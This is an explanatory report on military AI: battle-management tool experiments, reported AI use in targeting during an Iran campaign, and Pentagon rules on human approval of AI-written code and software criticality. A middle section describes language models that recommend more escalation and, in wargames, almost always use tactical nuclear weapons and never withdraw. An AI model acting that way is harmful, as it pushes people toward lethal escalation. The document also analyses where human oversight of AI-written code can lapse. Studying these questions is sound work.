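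The Air Force has released more detail about its own experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. In DASH, software teams sit beside them and have up to two weeks to build tools for them. The battle managers then solve simulated problems with and without the tools. Each problem takes minutes, so the results apply more directly to work done with Maven than to campaign planning in Thunderforge.

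| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest what could be done about a target | About 7 times faster than people | Machine errors about as common as human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | 10 options in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy "on par" with people; one tool 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full course of action | Under 1 minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% usable; people 48% |
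| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | Analysis still under way when the Air Force reported the results |

The reported speed advantage in the second experiment depends heavily on what people count. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold advantage by dividing options by seconds. Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, describing recommendations as "16-fold faster". Neither figure includes the time a person would need to read the options.

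Officials also described the quality of the software's recommendations differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was as accurate as people. It adds that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid in testing, and that a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both accounts can be true, since the human teams made mistakes too. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of a tool that chose a heat-seeking weapon for a target under cloud. A reviewer who did not consider the weather would miss that mistake.

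The volume of output makes such errors harder to catch. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to check one tool's output. The tools therefore ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, and a battle manager under pressure will presumably review only the first few.

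In the third experiment described in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), participants from the United States, Canada and Britain planned air strikes, moved aircraft from damaged bases and protected a drifting naval vessel. Henley reports that experts found 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the participants' options, but gives no scores for the other tools.

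Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains why the gap between the tools and the people was so wide. The organisers deliberately took people beyond their training, gave them one hour, and used unclassified substitutes for the data they knew from work. One participant, an enlisted airman, had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the people, unlike the computers, forgot under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had also reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them.

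Weather had spoiled options in DASH 2. The simulation could not fully include it in any of the 2025 experiments, so people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97% figure may therefore be a poor measure of the kind of mistake that General Claude described. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but a plan without them can still use the wrong weapon for the weather. One battle manager thought some outputs were about "80% solutions" and a good place to start.

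According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The result is still impressive, because people in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. However, the result does not show how a trained staff with its own data and a full day would compare.

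In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. One tool suggested what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third added support such as refuelling or jamming (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Different companies made the tools in each chain. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team's week of practice may explain part of the gain.

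Linking tools also makes them more likely to drop a good option. Suppose three linked tools each pass on the best option nine times out of ten. If their mistakes are independent, that option survives all three about 73% of the time, and the person at the end can't tell when it is missing. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions but that the analysis was not finished (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). The Air Force ran another two-week DASH in July, again on target recommendations and courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). This time a member of the Space Force led the crew, and researchers measured the operators' workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*.

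### Language models in simulated crises

Experts could call answers to the DASH problems valid or invalid, but whether to escalate a crisis is a matter of judgment. Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Models from Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen2 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven also treated countries differently, often recommending milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

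A headquarters that changed its model could therefore get more aggressive options from the same request. The commander would see three sensible-looking courses of action with either model. These models are now old, but the test would be easy to repeat on each new one.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly all of the games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a time limit and much more aggressive when a deadline approached. The study covers a small number of invented crises, and a model may behave differently when it advises a real staff than when it plays a leader. The effect of the deadline still seems worth testing in planning tools, because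 staffs turn to them when time is short.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command said its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage enormous amounts of data, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 5 March, those forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes in 38 days, about 340 a day.

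Officials have publicly described parts of the system. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) quotes Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command in 2025, as saying the command had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using the same system against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated in a Palantir video how Maven moves a detected target into a workflow for leaders to consider, which previously took eight or nine separate systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

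Hegseth was talking about lethal decisions, and officials have described less human control elsewhere. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, testified that AI "bots" converted top-secret intelligence to the lower secret level and sent it to cockpits within two or three seconds, a task that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. Conley said the arrangement put people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", and credited it with saving many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Having people monitor the process in this way may well be right when a crew is about to fly into range of a missile.

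The contribution of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is less certain because most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. Lyngaas cites multiple sources who say that it sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on press reports, write that Central Command used it through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets on the first day. In CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, a source familiar with Claude's military uses says that its main task was to summarise intelligence reports and bring out relevant information, and that people still ran the targeting process. The Pentagon was using Claude in Iran even after it had ordered the model's removal within six months during a dispute over contract terms.

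These accounts may describe the same work. If a model reads 5,000 reports and flags a warehouse for an analyst, one person could call that summarising and another could call it generating a target. The difference still matters for approval, because an analyst who reads a summary has to decide whether the warehouse is a target, while one who receives a ranked list of targets has to find a reason to remove the warehouse.

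A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If twenty commanders shared the approvals around the clock, each would have just under half an hour per target. Approval could have been slower, because armed forces usually prepare the targets for an opening attack long in advance. Preparing early gives people more time to check each target, but somebody then has to check again before the attack. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that misunderstandings about AI in the strikes have obscured the deeper question of how fast armed forces are giving up deliberation for speed.

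### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southeastern Iran. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and concluded that at least one US missile had hit the school and that more than 100 children had died. Iranian state media put the number at 168 or more.

A US military investigation reached a preliminary finding within two weeks, but it is publicly known only through people who spoke to reporters. They told The New York Times (2026) that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to an adjacent Iranian base, which US forces were attacking. Unnamed sources also told Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) that faulty or outdated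 intelligence was the likely cause.

The change of use was visible in satellite images. According to Just Security, they show that a fence separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the building gained bright paint and playgrounds. The agency still labelled the building a military target about ten years later. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

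In early July, more than 120 days after the Minab school strike, the administration had not formally released the investigation's findings or directly accepted blame, according to AP. A few days later, CNN reported that, according to three sources, officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", although the military's target-development platform contained alerts about that intelligence (relayed in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

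It is not known whether AI contributed. Some Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI was partly at fault, and in May Lyngaas wrote that its role, if any, was not yet clear. CBS News could not verify whether Claude was used in the strike. An old label in a database is enough to cause the error that the sources describe, even without AI. A language model could have repeated that label in a confident summary, but an image-recognition model could have detected the playgrounds.

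Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. To answer that, they would need to know what the screen showed when an officer approved the target. If it showed only coordinates and a military label, the officer had no sign that the information was ten years old, and the fault lies mainly in what the system left out. If it showed a warning, as CNN's sources suggest it may have, the system had provided the important information and people went ahead anyway.

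## AI-written code and the rule on human approval

AI models now write some of the Pentagon's code, and code determines, for example, whether a screen warns an officer that its data are ten years old. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), also known as DoW Instruction 8430.01, sets out who must approve AI-written code. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, approved the instruction on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September. Most of its 37 pages concern buying, sharing and securing software. Paragraph 3.6, less than three pages long, covers the use of AI to write software. The paragraph requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical and safety-critical functions, but the instruction defines neither term.

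### What paragraph 3.6 requires

Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the security, functionality and integrity of any code they generate or modify with AI. Harper (2026) infers in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that personnel could face consequences if things go badly. However, the Instruction sets no penalty and holds the whole team accountable as well as the individual, so other rules would determine what happens to a particular programmer.

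Teams must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input". Programmers normally use phrases like this for data from outside a program, such as text typed into a web form, which the program has to check before using. The comparison is a good one because a model's code may be fine, but the team needs evidence of that from a source other than the model.

Each component of the department, such as a military service or a defence agency, must also set up a "risk-based review". The review must at least include "human review and approval for AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functionality". The paragraph does not require the team to record who approved the change, although most version-control systems do that automatically.

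Developers may enter non-public code, configuration files, technical drawings and documents only into AI tools that run on the department's own systems and that its personnel have permission to use. A programmer who pastes a radar's source code into a public chatbot breaks this rule. Read literally, the rule would also stop a contractor from using a coding assistant on the company's own network to work on that code. That could be hard to enforce, because contractors write much of the military's software.

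An AI tool used for the department's proprietary software needs formal cybersecurity approval. The contract must bar the supplier from sharing government data and prompts or using them to train outside models, and officials must be able to audit how people use the tool. These limits protect secrets, but an approved tool can still write faulty code, such as code that reads the wrong clock.

Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. They include it in the software's evidence package, much like a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. If engineers discover that one version of a model often leaves out a security check, they can look up which systems it helped to write. But the record need not show which lines the model wrote, so engineers could not always use it to find the model's code within a system.

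The missing detail also weakens the approval rule, because a reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote a change can't know that the rule applies to it. A developer who rewrites half of a model's function may well think of it as her own work. The Department of War's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, advisory guidance on the department's code.mil website, addresses this by recommending that developers mark generated code with a comment and log the prompt and the model with each change.

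"Appropriate members" of development teams must have training in the principles of paragraph 3.6, including the flaws that AI-generated code commonly contains and how to write prompts that produce secure code. The Department of War lets its components choose these members. An approver from outside the development team might receive no training.

### Could software do the reviewing?

The Instruction requires all code that an AI tool suggests or generates, including scripts and automated tests, to go through the "same or similar rigorous code review and security testing processes" as hand-written code. Tests need review because if a model misinterprets a task, the same error can appear in both the code and its test, which then passes. Before the code joins the codebase, the review must check for security holes, safety implications, logical errors, subtle bugs, and copyright and licence problems.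 The Instruction expressly requires a person to approve the result only for security- or safety-critical functions.

A team that wanted software to do the whole lower-level review could find support in the text. Davies specified a human only for critical functions, which looks deliberate. Elsewhere she tells teams to automate testing, security scans and compliance checks as far as practical, and to run them continuously instead of treating them as final gates. Paragraph 3.6 itself allows components to automate software development with AI. A second model could therefore check the first model's code for logical errors while ordinary scanners search for known security holes and copied passages.

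The words "same or similar" are the main obstacle. If a second engineer reads every hand-written change, an automated scan of an AI-written change is hardly a similar review. *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, another part of the Department of War's code.mil guidance, says the department's reference design for development pipelines requires a person to review all code and configuration changes. The department's coding guide also says AI-assisted code "must undergo human review", but the guide is only advisory, and a note in the middle of the published page still describes it as a draft not for distribution.

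Automated review therefore seems to be enough for a non-critical change only if the team already relies on it for code that people write and no other rule requires human review. This standard could loosen without anyone amending the Instruction. A team that produces nine in ten changes with AI may decide that its two-person review has become too slow and move all its code to automated review. Its AI-written and hand-written code would still get the same review.

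### Who decides that a function is critical?

The Instruction's glossary defines 17 terms, including "software", but not "security-critical" or "safety-critical". Other Pentagon standards rank functions by how much harm a failure could do, but paragraph 3.6 does not tell teams to use those rankings for this purpose.

Code that checks passwords is clearly security-critical, and code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces is clearly safety-critical. The code that fades old position reports on the targeting screen is harder to classify. If it keeps an outdated symbol bright, it could lead to a strike on the wrong place, but it doesn't fire weapons, and a person chooses the target. Teams could reasonably disagree about whether this code is safety-critical or only a matter of display.

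The Instruction also doesn't specify who makes that judgment. Davies tells components to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level", which could be the team that wrote the change. A team that is behind schedule has an obvious reason to decide its change isn't critical.

The approval rule also omits mission-critical functions that are not safety- or security-critical. This is odd because Davies introduces paragraph 3.6 as a baseline for using AI in mission-critical software. Components must protect mission-critical functions in proportion to their importance, but she wants Components to automate that protection as far as possible.

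In *Coding Defense Solutions on the Fly with AI*, Lavelle (2025) describes a tool that could fall into this gap. Lavelle is a Navy officer who founded a software team staffed entirely by active-duty personnel. At 9:04 one morning, a P-8 patrol aircraft aviator asked him for help scheduling flights against moving submarines. By 12:40, Lavelle had sent him a working application of more than 5,000 lines, none of them written by a person. If the program gets a schedule wrong, an aircraft may arrive after the submarine has gone. The mission would then fail, even though nobody would be hurt and no attacker would gain access to a network. The present rule would require review of an AI-generated change to those calculations, but it would not expressly require a human approver.

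In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) found a similar reliance on local judgment in the department's preferred process for buying software. They took an imaginary AI programme through the planning phase and checked what guidance its managers would have at each step. Rules on human oversight were scattered across supplementary documents, which left programme offices to interpret them inconsistently. The study used policies from November 2025, before the Instruction, and covered buying AI systems, not reviewing AI-written code. But two programmes that must each decide what "safety-critical" means could easily reach different answers about the same function.

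Paragraph 3.6 requires human approval but not by a second person, so the developer who asked the model for the code could also approve it, even when everyone agrees that the function is critical. If a team already blocks changes that only their author has approved, the requirement to review AI-written code like hand-written code would preserve this practice, but a developer working alone has no such practice.

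### Prototypes, exceptions and the push for speed

The Instruction does not cover software that the department develops with money from four research budget categories, from basic research to advanced components and prototypes. It starts to apply if the software moves into acquisition or operational use. This exemption is sensible because a laboratory shouldn't need an approver for every experiment.

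The rule is harder to apply when a prototype is handed over. Teams must check AI-written code before it joins the codebase, but a prototype's code joined while it was still exempt. The Instruction does not specify whether anyone must review it later. Suppose a model wrote 30,000 of a prototype's 40,000 lines and a careful engineer can review 300 lines an hour. Reviewing the model's lines would take her 100 hours, plus the time needed to identify them. She might have to guess which lines the model wrote, because the prototype was also exempt from the rule about keeping records.

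The exemption depends on how the work is funded, so it doesn't always apply to the safest work. An officer who builds a scheduling tool for a squadron is probably not spending research funds, and the Instruction would then cover the tool from the first line of code. Software for an experimental armed drone could be exempt until the drone leaves the prototype stage, although other safety rules would apply to its test flights.

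Components can also ask for an exception. Under paragraph 3.10, they submit a request for an "alternate approach" through an online portal, which has the details of the process. The paragraph includes no criteria for granting a request and does not identify who decides. It also does not limit which parts of the Instruction a request can cover, so a component could in principle ask to drop human approval for critical functions. The portal may set tighter conditions. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could be another route, since the approval rule does not appear to rest on a statute.

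The more common pressure will probably come from the Instruction's general advice on speed. Davies tells components to give small teams authority over technical choices and to remove handoffs that slow them down, and an approver from outside the team is a handoff. She partly protects the approval rule by requiring any automation that uses AI to comply with paragraph 3.6, but nothing similar protects the earlier decision about whether a function is critical. A team can avoid the approval much more easily by classifying a change as routine than by applying for an exception.

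### Two changes in the pipeline

Suppose two programmers ask the same approved model for help. One maintains a dashboard that shows how many spare parts a squadron has left, and wants it to warn users when any part has less than 30 days' stock. The other maintains a jet's flight-control software, which protects the aircraft's structure by limiting how far the tail surfaces can move at high speed. The airspeed signal is noisy, so she asks for code to smooth it.

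Both changes contain a mistake. The dashboard code calculates daily use from the past year's average. A squadron that has just begun combat flying has 90 filters left and uses six a day, so it will run out in 15 days. Its average over the year is only two a day, so the dashboard shows 45 days of stock and gives no warning. The flight-control code averages the airspeed over the past second. If the jet gains ten knots every second in a dive, that average is five knots too low, and the software allows the tail to move further than the designers intended.

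The changes would typically go through these checks:

| Stage | Supply dashboard | Flight-control software |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The developer uses an approved tool and answers for the result | The same, although the code.mil guidance advises against using AI here |
| Code review | The team's usual review, often by a second engineer; the Instruction does not expressly require a human approver | A person must review and approve the change |
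| Testing | Automated tests and security scans; a failure blocks the change | Simulator, hardware and flight tests; test and safety engineers accept the results |
| Security authorization | The authorizing official has usually approved the pipeline already | The authorizing official decides whether the change needs a new decision |
| Release | The product manager approves it, or the pipeline releases it automatically | The service's airworthiness authority clears the new version to fly |

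Only part of this table comes from the Instruction. The Instruction requires a person to approve the flight-control change but does not specify who. The airworthiness decision comes from separate rules for military aircraft, which the Instruction does not mention. Some of the Instruction's security checks apply to both programs. For example, even teams whose testing is largely automated must plan periodic cyber tests by independent government testers.

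Testing and review could easily miss the dashboard's mistake. If the test data show steady use all year, the code gives the right answer and every test passes. A reviewer who has worked in supply might ask which average the code uses, but a security scanner would find nothing wrong. The first person to notice could be a sergeant who has run out of a part. Davies requires teams to collect feedback from users, so the team should at least hear about the shortage.

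The flight-control mistake has more chances to be caught. The approver may realise that averaging introduces a delay, and an engineer who flies steep dives in the simulator should notice it, though tests at a constant speed would not reveal it. The human approval that the Instruction requires is only one of several checks, and perhaps not the most effective.

The approval rule probably matters most for software that no body like an airworthiness authority oversees. The rule applies to functions rather than whole systems, so even a simple supply program can contain code that needs the stricter review. Most changes to the first programmer's dashboard might not need a human approver under the Instruction, but he would need one if he asked the model to make even a small change to who can log in, because access control is a security-critical function.

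### Guidance and practice in military software teams

The Department of War's code.mil guidance is stricter than the Instruction about critical code. It advises teams not to let AI write or modify authentication code, encryption, or safety- or mission-critical software, though AI may help review code people have written. Under this guidance, the flight-control programmer should have written the smoothing code herself. Both documents come from the same part of the Pentagon, since the chief information officer also leads the code.mil project, according to the Department of Defense's *AI4SDLC DoD CIO Guidance* (2025). A team that lets a model write encryption code and has a person approve it complies with the binding Instruction but does not follow the code.mil advice.

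In its guidance, the Department of War encourages using AI for more routine work, such as repetitive code, documentation, first drafts of tests, and scripts that set up cloud servers. For testing, it advises teams that lack good records or a stable test environment to start small, with a single service or a few test cases, away from live systems and with strict human review.

The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* sets out a six-level scale of what an AI agent may do on a given task. At level 0 it only gives advice, and at level 1 it drafts code that a person applies by hand. At level 2 it proposes a complete set of edits with a test plan, and at level 3 it can run commands inside a closed-off environment. At level 4 it can submit a change for merging, but a person decides whether to merge it. At level 5 it merges and deploys the change itself. The department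 doesn't recommend level 5 for most environments and would require formal governance and executive authorization for it.

The guidance recommends that most teams start at levels 1 and 2. Teams that handle anything more sensitive than Impact Level 2, one of the lowest grades, should stay at levels 0 and 1 until they have tested their controls. The scale applies to tasks, so a developer could use level 0 for a sensitive change and level 2 for routine tests. This is more practical than a single setting for a whole team, but it relies on developers to judge each task correctly.

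The agent guidance also addresses which approvals a contractor may give, a question the Instruction leaves open. The Department of War wants each programme to specify in advance which approvals of AI-generated work are reserved for government personnel. Otherwise, a contractor's employee could write a change with AI and a colleague could approve it, with no government official involved until the security authorization.

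Volume can undermine any of these arrangements. If an agent submits 60 changes overnight, a reviewer with an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. The guidance warns that human review becomes "compliance theater" when reviewers can't keep pace, and recommends that teams track how much AI output they produce and compare it with how much people review. It also suggests having a separate agent check the output first. That might save reviewers time, but it could make them less careful if the checking agent is usually right.

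The Air Force Sustainment Center, which maintains software for aircraft and other systems, has kept its existing checks. GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that Kurt Jarvis, chief technology officer of the center's software directorate, compares AI to a new intern and told a conference that he had not changed the pipeline's quality gates. The pipeline runs faster and more often, and people remain responsible for reviewing and approving the final product. Keeping the gates prevents AI from becoming an excuse for lower standards, but they were built for the mistakes and pace of human programmers. If the pipeline runs three times as often, more computers can handle the extra scans, but the extra reviews will require more reviewers or longer hours.

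Jarvis would also like his developers to generate less new code. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Software Official*, he describes using AI to search decades of trusted Air Force software for code they can reuse. An old function has held up through years of use, but it may depend on assumptions that don't hold in a new system. For example, code that corrects for the drift of one aircraft's sensor could make a different sensor less accurate.

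Lavelle has increased his testing instead. He estimates that the submarine-hunting planner would have needed five end-to-end tests if he had written it himself, but he ran thirty before he felt confident in the AI's calculations. This is one programmer's account of one tool, and the number of tests doesn't measure how many errors remained. His account suggests that some of the time AI saves in writing code goes into checking it. He still finished in under four hours, whereas he says a basic version used to take a couple of weeks.

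Leroy Mrozowski leads software modernisation at the Navy's Dahlgren division, which works on weapons and combat systems. He said that teams across the division reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production, according to GovCIO Media & Research. The teams use an OpenAI model hosted inside their own network, and developers have the final say over each suggestion. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office likes rejection rates as a metric because a team that accepts everything will end up with "some ugly code".

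A 70% rejection rate shows that Dahlgren's developers don't simply accept whatever the model produces, but it's less clear how carefully they review the code. Programmers who use autocomplete tools often dismiss suggestions within a second because they had something else in mind, and if Mrozowski counts those, the figure is weak evidence of careful review. If he means finished changes that a second engineer sent back, a 70% rate would be remarkable, but it might also mean that the model was poor. The rate also doesn't measure how many faults are in the 30% that the teams accept. To find out, Dahlgren would need to count the errors that users and testers later find in the accepted code and compare them with the errors in code its engineers wrote by hand.

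## How a function comes to be ranked as critical

Instruction 8430.01 requires a person to approve AI-written changes to critical code, so a programmer first has to know which code is critical. US rules rank software in three ways. Safety engineers rank it by how much harm a failure could do and how much control the software has. Security engineers rank it by how much of the mission would be lost if it failed. Officials who oversee the government's use of AI rank it by what an agency uses it for, such as hiring staff or running a dam. A function can therefore rank high on one scale and low on another.

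### Harm and control

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the Pentagon's main standard for preventing accidents with military equipment. It applies from design to disposal and covers "mishaps", events that unintentionally cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. DeLuca and Vega (2024) point out in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* that a separate Pentagon instruction directs each programme's lead systems engineer to use the standard's method.

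For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible mishap with its probability. If a model of pump has failed twice in 10,000 hours, they can calculate a failure rate. The Department of Defense rejects this approach for software because a single software function has no comparable record of failures. Engineers instead combine severity with the software's degree of control over the hardware.

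Severity has four levels, and any one of the results in a row is enough to reach that level:

| Severity | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
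| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

A fault that wrecks a $12 million drone is classed as catastrophic even if nobody is near it. "Safety-critical" covers the top two levels, catastrophic and critical, while "safety-related" covers marginal and negligible.

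Software control has five categories. In category 1, autonomous, the software controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing else can detect a fault and intervene before the mishap. In category 2, semi-autonomous, the software also controls the hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene. Category 2 also includes displays that require an immediate, predetermined response, such as a cockpit pull-up alarm.

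In category 3 (redundant fault tolerant), the software issues a command that a person or another device must complete, and the system has independent backups for each hazard. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions also belongs here if there are several such backups. In category 4 (influential), the software gives an operator information for a decision, but nobody has to act to avoid a mishap. Category 5 is for software with no effect on safety.

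The severity and the control category together give the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, a programme must analyse the software's requirements (what it should do), its architecture (how the main parts fit together), its design (how each part works) and its code. It must also do in-depth safety testing. At index 2, the programme doesn't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 it doesn't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing. Index 5 requires no safety work once safety engineers have agreed that the function doesn't affect safety.

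These figures come from the 2012 text and still appear to be current. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version of that text, known as Change 1, and a standards catalogue lists it as the latest edition. The amendments that DeLuca and Vega describe in *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) concern harm to civilians during military operations, not the software matrix. DeLuca and Vega also report that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The group could recommend revising the standard, cancelling it in favour of a non-government one, or replacing parts of it. A revision would be called 882F, but there is no sign yet that the Pentagon has published one.

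### Flight-control software and a planning aid

The flight-control software that limits how far a jet's tail surfaces can move has the highest criticality ranking. If it allows too much movement at high speed, the tail could break and the crew could die, so the severity is catastrophic. The software moves the surfaces itself many times a second, so no pilot could correct a wrong limit in time. If nothing else can intervene either, its control is autonomous and the index is 1.

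Each kind of analysis can find different mistakes. For example, the lag in the programmer's averaged airspeed is a design fault. The code would implement that design correctly, so an engineer who read only the code might find nothing wrong. The index also doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so code from a language model needs the same analysis as an engineer's.

Adding a safeguard doesn't necessarily lower the rank. If an independent mechanism could detect the wrong limit and hold the tail in time, the software would be classed as semi-autonomous, but the index would stay at 1. To reach index 2, the system would have to meet the stricter definition of redundant fault tolerance.

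Another example is a planning aid that shows the heaviest vehicle each bridge on a route can carry. One bridge has a limit of 75 tonnes for wheeled vehicles but only 60 for tracked ones, and the code looks up the wheeled limit for a tank. A staff officer sees 75, sends a 65-tonne tank across, and the bridge collapses and kills the crew. The severity is again catastrophic, but the software only gave information to the officer, who could have checked the engineers' survey. If the software counts as influential, the index is 3.

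The programme must then analyse the aid's requirements and architecture and test it in depth, but nobody has to analyse its design or code for safety. An engineer reading the code would have a good chance of noticing that it looks up the wheeled limit for a tracked vehicle. A test would reveal the mistake only if it used a bridge whose wheeled and tracked limits differ.

Even index 3 may be too low a priority for this aid. The Department of Defense describes influential software as providing "safety-related" information, a term it reserves for marginal or negligible consequences. A wrong bridge limit can kill people, so this aid's information is safety-critical. However, the matrix includes an index for influential software with catastrophic consequences, so such cases were presumably expected.

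Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) take the stricter view in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They hold that software supplying safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard must be ranked at least category 3, "redundant fault tolerant", which gives it an index of 2. This seems closer to the definitions, and it would add an analysis of the planning aid's design. But category 3 also requires several independent backups, and a planning aid with no backup doesn't fit neatly into any category.

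Some planning errors may get no index at all. If a planning tool routes a column within range of enemy artillery and soldiers die, a safety engineer could reasonably treat the deaths as a tactical problem rather than a mishap, because deliberate enemy fire caused them. The brigade's choice between a floating bridge and a railway bridge depended largely on expected losses to artillery, so it might never go through this matrix.

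### The credit for having a person in between

When a hazard is catastrophic, replacing autonomous software with software that only informs a person changes the index from 1 to 3, and the programme no longer has to analyse the design or the code. Skipping those analyses makes sense only if the person catches the errors that the analyses would have found.

The matrix doesn't account for how well that person can check the tool's output. The reduction is the same whether an officer has an hour and the original bridge survey or ten seconds and a green tick on the screen. Suppose a tool rates 10,000 bridges. With the full analysis, 20 of its ratings would be dangerously wrong, and with the lighter analysis 100 would be. The officer has to catch 80 of those 100 to match the fully analysed tool working alone. If he catches half, 50 dangerous ratings get through instead of 20.

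Elsewhere in the standard, the Department of Defense is much warier of relying on people. It lists ways of reducing risk in order of effectiveness, starting with removing the hazard by design. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when the possible harm is catastrophic or critical. An instruction telling officers to check every bridge limit is a procedure, so a programme that claims the influential category because of such an instruction is relying on one of the least effective safeguards on the list.

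Software counts as influential only if nobody has to act to avoid a mishap. A route-planning tool meets this condition if an officer must approve each route before anyone moves, because doing nothing is safe. If the tool instead sends the route to the drivers unless someone objects, safety depends on an officer stepping in, so the category doesn't apply. Requiring approval can therefore justify a lower rank, but monitoring can't.

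### When the function is an AI model

Engineers can read ordinary code whether a person or a model wrote it. Reading the code helps much less when a neural network performs the function itself, because the network's behaviour depends on a great many numbers set during training.

For this reason, Nagy and Sivapragasam think the work for index 1 would probably be impossible to complete on such a function. One standard test for ordinary code checks that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the code limits the tail when the speed is above 400 knots and the landing gear is up, testers vary the speed and the gear separately. A network has no such list of conditions. Trying every possible input would take far too long even for a small system, and for some designs it is impossible in principle.

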